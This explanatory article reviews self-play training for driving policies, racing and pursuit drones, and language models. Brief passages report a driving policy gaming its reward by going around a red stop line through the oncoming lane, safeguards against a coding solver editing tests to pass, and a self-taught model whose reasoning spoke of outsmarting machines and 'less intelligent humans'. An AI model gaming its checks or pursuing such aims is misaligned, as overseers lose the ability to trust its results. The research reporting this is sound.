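Researchers have also used self-play to train policies for cars and small racing drones from scratch. The drones then raced in the real world without further training, but nearly all the evidence about cars comes from simulation.

### Why driving is a different kind of game

When two cars crash, both drivers lose, so driving is not zero-sum. It poses the same coordination problem as *Battle of the Sexes*. Two cars that meet on a narrow road without markings pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and two copies of one policy will settle on the same side. If they settle on the left and one of them then meets a person who keeps right, they collide. More self-play would not reveal the problem, because both copies always keep to the same side.

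The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games would be of little use in driving even if it applied. It covers the worst possible opponent, which on the road is a driver determined to cause a crash, and the safest response to such a driver is not to drive at all. A useful driver has to assume that other people also want to avoid a collision and predict how they will try to do so.

### One network, many drivers

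In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. It gives each driver a list of nearby vehicles, lanes, road edges and traffic lights instead of camera images. In under ten days, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. At the team's figure of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

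The policy learned with PPO and controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. If all of them had also wanted the same things, the policy would have met only one style of driving. The team therefore gave each road user its own size, handling and reward. The reward has nine parts, including reaching a destination, staying in lane, driving smoothly and avoiding collisions, and the simulator draws most of their weights at random. For example, a collision costs

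α + 0.1v,

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, the most reckless driver loses 1, as much as it gains by reaching a destination, and the most cautious loses 4. The network receives the weights of the driver it controls but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with strangers whose priorities it cannot see. After training, the team can choose a cautious driver simply by setting the weights.

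The team deliberately included some bad driving. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked hard for no reason. The team did not train on these drivers' own experience, so the policy learned to deal with bad driving without learning to imitate it.

People still had to design the game carefully, as the traffic lights show. Gigaflow's discount factor gives a horizon of five minutes, so waiting ten seconds at a red light reduces the value of a later reward by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 18%. The penalty for running a light is a random number between 0 and 1. If drivers expect a reward of 1 on the other side and there is no danger of a crash, about 3% of them would gain by running a ten-second light, and 18% by running a one-minute light. The team therefore limited red lights to ten seconds, and found in later tests that the policy still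 waited at longer ones.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tested whether random weights make drivers behave differently, using a similar system at the University of Tartu. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that 49% of collisions involved at least one driver from the tenth with the lowest collision penalties, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a driver.

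### What the driving benchmarks tested

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of their recordings or scenarios:

| Benchmark | How the other cars drive | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Hand-written rules | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | A formula, along the centre of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
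| Waymax | A formula, along paths that people drove | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The Intelligent Driver Model is a formula that sets a car's speed by its distance from the vehicle in front. Waymax has no official overall score, so the team created its own. CARLA was also a weaker test of new surroundings than nuPlan and Waymax, because Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's. Their maps come from real cities and contain real sensor errors, so the nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar roads.

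The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Its developers watched every collision and judged that the policy had caused and could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a car controlled by a formula swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way. The developers published the videos, so readers can check this judgement.

In a separate test, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes in the United States. This is weak evidence of safety on real roads, because every other driver in the test was a copy of the policy with its weights set for caution, and the team had removed the random disturbances used in training.

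The paper describes the policy as performing well among human drivers, but the other cars in these benchmarks did not respond as people would. A realism test that compares simulated traffic with recordings gives a better idea of how human the driving looked. Gigaflow scored 0.62 and the best imitation method 0.66. The useful range is narrow, since the recordings themselves score 0.72 and a policy that never moves scores 0.50. Gigaflow matched people's speeds less well than any of the imitation methods.

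### Driving alongside people

Gigaflow avoided the problem of which side to drive on by rewarding cars for following the direction of their lane. Other conventions are harder to write down. Sisask and colleagues tested the Tartu policies, which had no reward for giving way at the lines where a side road meets a main road. In 63 scenarios, two copies of a policy approached a junction on course for a collision. They never crashed, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the lines changed the outcome only once. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning the rule that people follow, and a person on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

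The reward also had a loophole. The policy lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only its own side of the road, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. On CARLA's main test routes, the two Tartu policies scored about 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. This is not a failed replication, because the team used much smaller networks, a different simulator and its own city's map. Most of the recorded red-light violations also came from a difference between the two simulators' rules. But the behaviour at junctions and the loophole show that a policy can do well among copies of itself and still drive in ways that would be dangerous on a real street.

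Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to teach such conventions with a small amount of human driving. They first trained a network to imitate recorded drivers. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a simple reward for arriving safely and a penalty for moving away from the imitation network, much like the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. To test it, they put the policy into 10,000 new scenarios in which all other road users repeated what real people had done:

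| Human driving used | Collisions the policy caused | Drove off the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of recorded human driving cut these collisions by two thirds, and adding more recordings hardly helped. By comparison, an imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. However, the policy trained with half an hour of recordings left the road more than twice as often as one trained without human data, so the combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

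The change in driving style is clearer. The policy trained without human data rushed through gaps and reached its goal in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policy trained with human data. Rushing also made crashes worse. Of the collisions caused by the policy trained without human data, 23% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the other policy.

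Replayed people cannot react to the policy, so the test measures how well it fits in with human traffic, not how well it cooperates. A policy can also overfit to the replays. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly against replayed drivers, and these agents caused collisions with them in only 0.2–0.3% of scenarios. However, when driving among copies of themselves, they crashed more often than the policies trained by self-play with human data. Even those self-play policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases in the 200 hardest scenarios.

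### From simulated traffic to the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception, which turns camera and sensor data into a list of objects. A real car's perception system sometimes misses objects or locates them incorrectly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by applying self-play to end-to-end models, which work from sensor data.

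Other researchers have changed how the simulated road users behave. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow treated them as small vehicles. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads is that the policies don't behave like humans, and it rewards the policy for staying close to a large model of human driving.

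PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving lorries, says that it already trains its driving policy through self-play and that a separate safety layer then checks each planned path for collisions. A good record on the road would therefore be evidence about the whole system, not self-play alone.

### Racing drones

The best evidence from real machines comes from a much smaller setting, indoor drone racing. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained at the University of Zurich to race 220-gram drones around a 75-metre track with seven gates. Up to four drones race at once, at up to 22 metres per second. They must fly through the same gates, and the air pushed down by one drone can knock another off course.

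The policy trained in a simulator. In 75% of cases, it faced past versions of itself, with newer versions chosen more often. By the end of training, the latest version was about 37 times as likely to be chosen as the first. The other opponents came from a pool of 20 fixed policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone as fast as possible and ignored their opponents. The other 16 came from a group of four agents that had learned by racing one another. The team calls this a league, but unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, the policies in the pool were not trained to exploit the main agent's weaknesses.

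Geles and colleagues compared this training with simpler methods in 64,000 simulated races between four drones. The agents trained alone had the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds on average, but failed to finish most races. Agents trained only against past versions of themselves averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the race distance. Agents that also trained against the pool had the highest completion rate and averaged 4.96 seconds. The opponents in this test were produced by the same methods as those in the pool, so these agents had already trained against similar opponents.

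A policy does not have that advantage when it races against copies of itself. In races with four drones, the policies trained with and without the pool both completed about 90% of the distance. The pool helped when there were more drones than in training, but even the policy trained with it completed only 56% of the distance with eight drones.

The four agents that had trained together show how narrow learned cooperation can be. They almost never hit one another, because each had settled on its own path around the track. When copies of just one agent raced each other, they all tried to follow the same path, and completion fell to about 60%. The unmarked road posed the same problem; here the agents are rivals, but they still share an interest in not crashing.

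The agents trained alone took the most first places even though they crashed often, so safer flying did not always win. Geles and colleagues could also shift the balance between speed and safety by changing the reward, which penalised flying very close to another drone. The league policy's caution therefore came partly from this hand-written penalty, not only from its varied opponents.

### Choosing opponents in a chase

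A study of drones that catch other drones in nets gives a larger and cleaner comparison of ways to choose opponents. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three pursuers and one evader in a simulator. In their main method, each side played half its games against the latest opponent and half against past ones chosen by PFSP, the weighting that AlphaStar used to favour hard opponents. They also trained pursuers against only the latest evader, and against a scripted evader that never learned. The table gives the share of 10,000 chases that ended in a catch:

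| Evader's training | PFSP pursuers | Latest-opponent pursuers | Pursuers trained on a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFSP | 88.4% | 22.5% | 3.5% |
| Latest opponent only | 93.3% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| Against scripted pursuers | 91.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| None (scripted) | 88.1% | 69.3% | 65.2% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of PFSP, because the PFSP pursuers had trained against the evader in that row and its predecessors. But they also did best against the other evaders, including the two that the other pursuers had trained against. Playing only the latest opponent therefore hurt performance far more here than in AlphaStar's ablation. The percentages are precise because there were many chases, but one lucky or unlucky training run could still have skewed them.

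### Against a champion

Geles and colleagues raced their policy against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. He knew the track from earlier experiments and had two hours of practice. Alone on the track, he was almost as fast as the policy, with a best flying lap of 5.19 seconds to its 5.10.

| Race | Number of races | Distance completed by the policy | Distance completed by Schaepper |
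|---|---|---|---|
| One drone against him | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against him | 4 | 92% | 58% |

A computer-controlled drone finished first in all nine races. If every drone had been equally likely to win, that would happen about 1% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain it. But nine races against one person are limited evidence for the word "superhuman" in the title. The competition was also uneven, because a system of 42 cameras gave the policy every drone's position and speed, while Schaepper saw only the video from his own drone.

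Schaepper said that falling behind at the start pushed him into riskier flying, which is consistent with his many crashes. The policy did not take more risks when it was behind, though it seldom was. Their drones touched in mid-air once, in a one-against-one race. These races are encouraging evidence that a policy trained only with programs can fly safely near a person, but they tested it only near a rival who mostly flew behind it on a known track.

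### What got the drones out of the simulator

The drones needed no further training because the simulator was close enough to reality. Geles and colleagues based its physics partly on data from real flights and added a rough model of the air beneath each drone. In a separate experiment, one drone flew in circles below another. A policy trained without the air model had trouble holding the lower drone's height, while one trained with it sped the drone up to escape the turbulence.

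No simulator is exact, so the team also varied the drones' thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% and their mass by up to 5%, and delayed commands by up to 40 milliseconds. The policy therefore had to react to what its drone was actually doing and could not memorise a sequence of commands. The team did not test how much these variations helped, but the Tartu team's driving policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the controls respond differently, until training included random changes of up to 10% in steering and acceleration.

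Training speed also mattered. The racing policy needed 200 million steps, which took 27 hours on one GPU, and its crashes damaged no hardware. Its main reward, progress towards the next gate, was easy to measure and unambiguous. The pool of opponents exposed the policy to flying styles it would not have encountered by racing only its past versions.

Gigaflow simulates driving quickly, with random conditions and varied drivers. Driving is harder than drone racing because the simulator must also model people's behaviour accurately, and no equations describe people as well as they describe a drone. A reward for good driving is also much harder to write than one for reaching a gate, as the policy that slipped around the red light showed. Even the drones depended on cameras around their arena and on a desktop computer that chose their actions, so they could not yet have raced anywhere else.

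## Self-play with language models

Researchers tested self-play policies for cars and drones on driving and racing, the skills the policies were trained on. Some researchers make the bolder claim that language models get better at mathematics and other reasoning by playing games against themselves. Test scores rise after such training, although much of the rise probably comes from abilities the models already had.

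### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

An early attempt used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. One player knows a secret word and tries to get a second player, who is trying to guess it, to say it without realising. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues trained language models on this game and found that the models' reasoning improved.

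*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three other text games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. One model plays both sides. On each turn it reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and gives its move. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, with no reward before the end. Each run took between 16 and 28 hours on eight GPUs.

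The two roles in a game are often unequal. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player has an advantage, so a win in that role is weaker evidence that the model played well. Liu's team therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

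The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the team also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
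| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model. But imitation alone produced more than half of the gain for the two Qwen models, which means much of their improvement didn't require self-play. The variety of games also mattered little. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after playing only Kuhn poker, and adding the other two games raised its score by about one point.

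Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. A model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but gained less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model. The team takes the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting its opponent instead of continuing to learn. That may be right, but continued learning would also raise the win rate, and a model that still loses over a third of its games has plenty left to learn from that opponent.

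The team thinks that three habits carry over from the games to mathematics: working through cases, calculating expected values and spotting patterns. It used GPT-4.1 to look for them in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising because few mathematics problems require it. These counts fit the team's explanation, but they can't show that the model learned the habits from the games, because working through cases is a standard way to solve a mathematics problem and the models had been trained on a lot of mathematics before they played any games.

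### New skills or old ones?

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points from self-play, while the two models with further training gained only 1.4 and 2. A base model has learned to predict text but has had little training in following instructions or answering in a required format, so the base models may have learned from the games mostly what they would have learned from ordinary further training.

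The game results support this suspicion. Before self-play, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. The model probably often failed to give a legal move. After training on all three games, it won an average of 59.5% across six games, three of them new to it. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without self-play.

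Octothinker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, rose from 30.8 to 49.3. It can't have learned chemistry or law from playing noughts and crosses, so it must have become better at using what it already knew.

Scores for base models also depend heavily on how researchers test them. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives Qwen3-4B-Base an average of 24.1 on what appear to be the same six mathematics benchmarks, before any training on games. The figures from Liu's team average 32.4. This eight-point difference is almost as large as the gain the team reports from self-play.

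Another possible confound is that reinforcement learning can improve some base models even when the reward carries no useful information, because it strengthens existing behaviour. Liu and colleagues discuss this and point out that games against a random opponent, which also gave noisy rewards, did not help. This control is useful, but a random opponent also changes the games themselves, so a cleaner test would keep the self-play games and assign the wins at random.

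Later work finds similar gains with related methods. *Self-Play Search Distillation* trains a model on the results of searching through game moves. The model's average score on the six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%. *Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up to SPIRAL, found that training on several games beat training on a single game on six of nine benchmarks. *GameSmith* (2026) aims to scale up self-play with artificially generated games. These studies make it more likely that the gains are real, but they don't show whether the models learned new ways of reasoning.

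### Setting problems for oneself

A model can also practise by setting tasks for itself, which makes it easier to train on something close to the skill people want. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to propose and solve puzzles about short Python programs. In each puzzle, the model had to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. The process started from one program, which returned its input.

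Python provides the reliable part of the reward. It runs each proposed program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives two different results, and otherwise records the correct output. The solver is rewarded for a correct answer. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer receives

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right in seven of eight. The proposer receives no reward for impossible or trivial puzzles.

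Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 27.5 to 38.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. A separate project had trained the same starting model on about 8,500 existing mathematics problems and reached 38.5. Averaged across coding and mathematics, the self-taught model scored 46.8 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7. The self-taught model reached this level without a collection of problems, which is a considerable achievement, but self-play again seems to have brought out the base model's abilities more than it extended them.

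The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised in code gives better evidence of transfer. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points after self-play, compared with 3.6 or 4.6 points, depending on the reward, after training on 22,000 existing coding problems. Larger coding models gained more overall, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from self-play, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on existing mathematics problems.

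The self-taught Llama model also wrote some disturbing passages while reasoning, including one about aiming to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". Isolated passages from a small model are weak evidence that it had any such aim, but they show that checking only the final answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised.

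### Planting bugs and repairing them

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the same idea to real software. They used a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta in two roles:

1. The injector explores a software project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks some of the code. It also removes or weakens tests so that they no longer reveal the damage.
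2. The solver receives the broken project and a description of the missing tests, written as code. It has to repair the project so that all the tests pass.

Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the injector's changes and that enough of them fail afterwards. The system also restores each changed file in turn to check that each one contributes to the bug. Before it grades a repair, it restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It deletes the project's history, where the solver could otherwise look up the original code.

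The injector loses 1 point for an invalid bug and 0.8 for a valid one that the solver always or never repairs. Otherwise, it receives 1 − 1.8s, where s is again the solver's success rate. It therefore receives 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts, but only 0.1 for one that the solver repairs half the time. When a repair fails, the system can use the resulting broken code as a new bug, which gives the solver practice with mistakes like its own.

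The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. These benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play model never saw in this training, so it had learned more than how to solve the problems its own injector produced.

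The method still relies heavily on human work, because people wrote the projects and most of what the tests check. Wei and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods like Absolute Zero. They argue that someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter might learn everything about Python but would never discover the knowledge in real software. A model that learns only from its own puzzles has the same limit.

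### How the practice goes wrong

Automatic checks can show that a task is valid, but not that it is worth practising. When Wei's team simply asked the injector for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The team got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code, and the best results by also having it undo past changes to the project. People therefore had to decide what a useful bug looks like, much as OpenAI decided which events in Dota 2 to reward.

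Competition between the two roles contributed little. Wei's team found almost no benefit from telling the injector how often the solver succeeded, perhaps because a single noisy number carries little information about what makes a bug difficult. In *Absolute Zero*, training only the solver lowered the overall score by 1.4 points. The proposer was normally shown earlier puzzles and told to write something different, and removing those examples lowered the score by 3 points. A varied supply of tasks with reliable answers seems to matter more than an opponent that learns to set harder ones.

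That supply needs to keep changing. A model that practised only on bugs saved from earlier self-play did worse than one that kept producing new bugs. A model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them.

*PopuLoRA* (2026) reports that a model that sets its own problems gradually settles on ones it can reliably write and solve, so the range of problems narrows long before the model reaches its limit. *PopuLoRA* therefore trains separate populations of teachers and students and matches them against each other. Teachers earn rewards for problems that are hard for the student they face, and the system replaces some members with new combinations of others. Of these methods, this is the closest to AlphaStar's league, although the teachers set problems instead of playing the same game as the students.

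*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a third participant to the bug game, a frozen teacher that attempts the same repairs as the student. If the teacher succeeds where the student fails, the bug is hard for the student but solvable. The student's success rate alone can't distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one. *R-Diverse* (2026) addresses another version of the narrowing problem, in which the training problems only appear varied.

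Outside code and mathematics, reliable answers are harder to get. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one role write instructions and the other follow them. It needs a separate reward function to score the responses, and it also uses a score the model gives itself. If either score rewards the wrong qualities, further training will reinforce them.

Other methods called self-play can improve a model only up to a limit. In self-play fine-tuning, a model learns to prefer human answers to the ones its earlier version wrote. Once it writes like the human examples, it can learn nothing more from the comparison. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) makes this argument mathematically and tests a method of this kind on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average score on four benchmarks stopped improving after the third of six rounds.

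### Is there a right way to play?

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built superhuman poker programs, doubts that self-play will do for language models what it did for Go, even though they seem to be following AlphaGo's path by learning from human data and then improving by thinking for longer. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he explained that self-play in a two-player zero-sum game aims for a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone. That suits a Go player, but Brown says that outside such games it is "not a useful policy anymore".

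In his example, one model sets mathematics questions and another answers them. The first could win by setting 30-digit multiplications, which are difficult but teach nothing interesting. The reward in *Absolute Zero* does not rule this out. If the solver gets such a multiplication right once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875, the same as for an interesting problem of equal difficulty.

Brown's work on Diplomacy, a negotiation game for seven players, led him to a related objection. He first tried to calculate a theoretically optimal strategy, as he had for poker, but found that the program had to adapt to the other players. He compares this to joining a table where everyone speaks French and it is no use insisting on English. Copies of one model could settle on conventions that nobody else shares.

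*SPIRAL* avoids part of this problem by using zero-sum games, where it is at least clear what good play means. But the theory covers only the games, so the claim that a better poker player will also be better at algebra depends entirely on the test results.

Software offers a stronger reply to Brown, because working code and passing tests are useful whoever wrote them, and real projects keep the tasks reasonably close to what programmers do. The gains on human-written problem descriptions suggest that the model had not just developed conventions that worked only with its copy. They don't show that it would write software people find easy to read or maintain, because the reward measured only whether tests passed.

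*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested the objection more directly. Its models played Deal or No Deal, in which two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. The researchers could make the game cooperative, competitive or something in between by changing the scoring. After each round of self-play, they trained the model to imitate its more successful games.

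When the models played with copies of themselves, their scores rose to between 14 and 17 times their original level. With people, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the untrained ones, in both cooperation and competition. Self-play in a partly cooperative language task can therefore produce skills that also work with people. One likely reason is that the models already knew how people talk and bargain, so they did not have to invent their own conventions. The smaller gain with people suggests that some of the improvement depended on playing with a copy, although the untrained models may also have scored higher with people, who could help them reach a deal.
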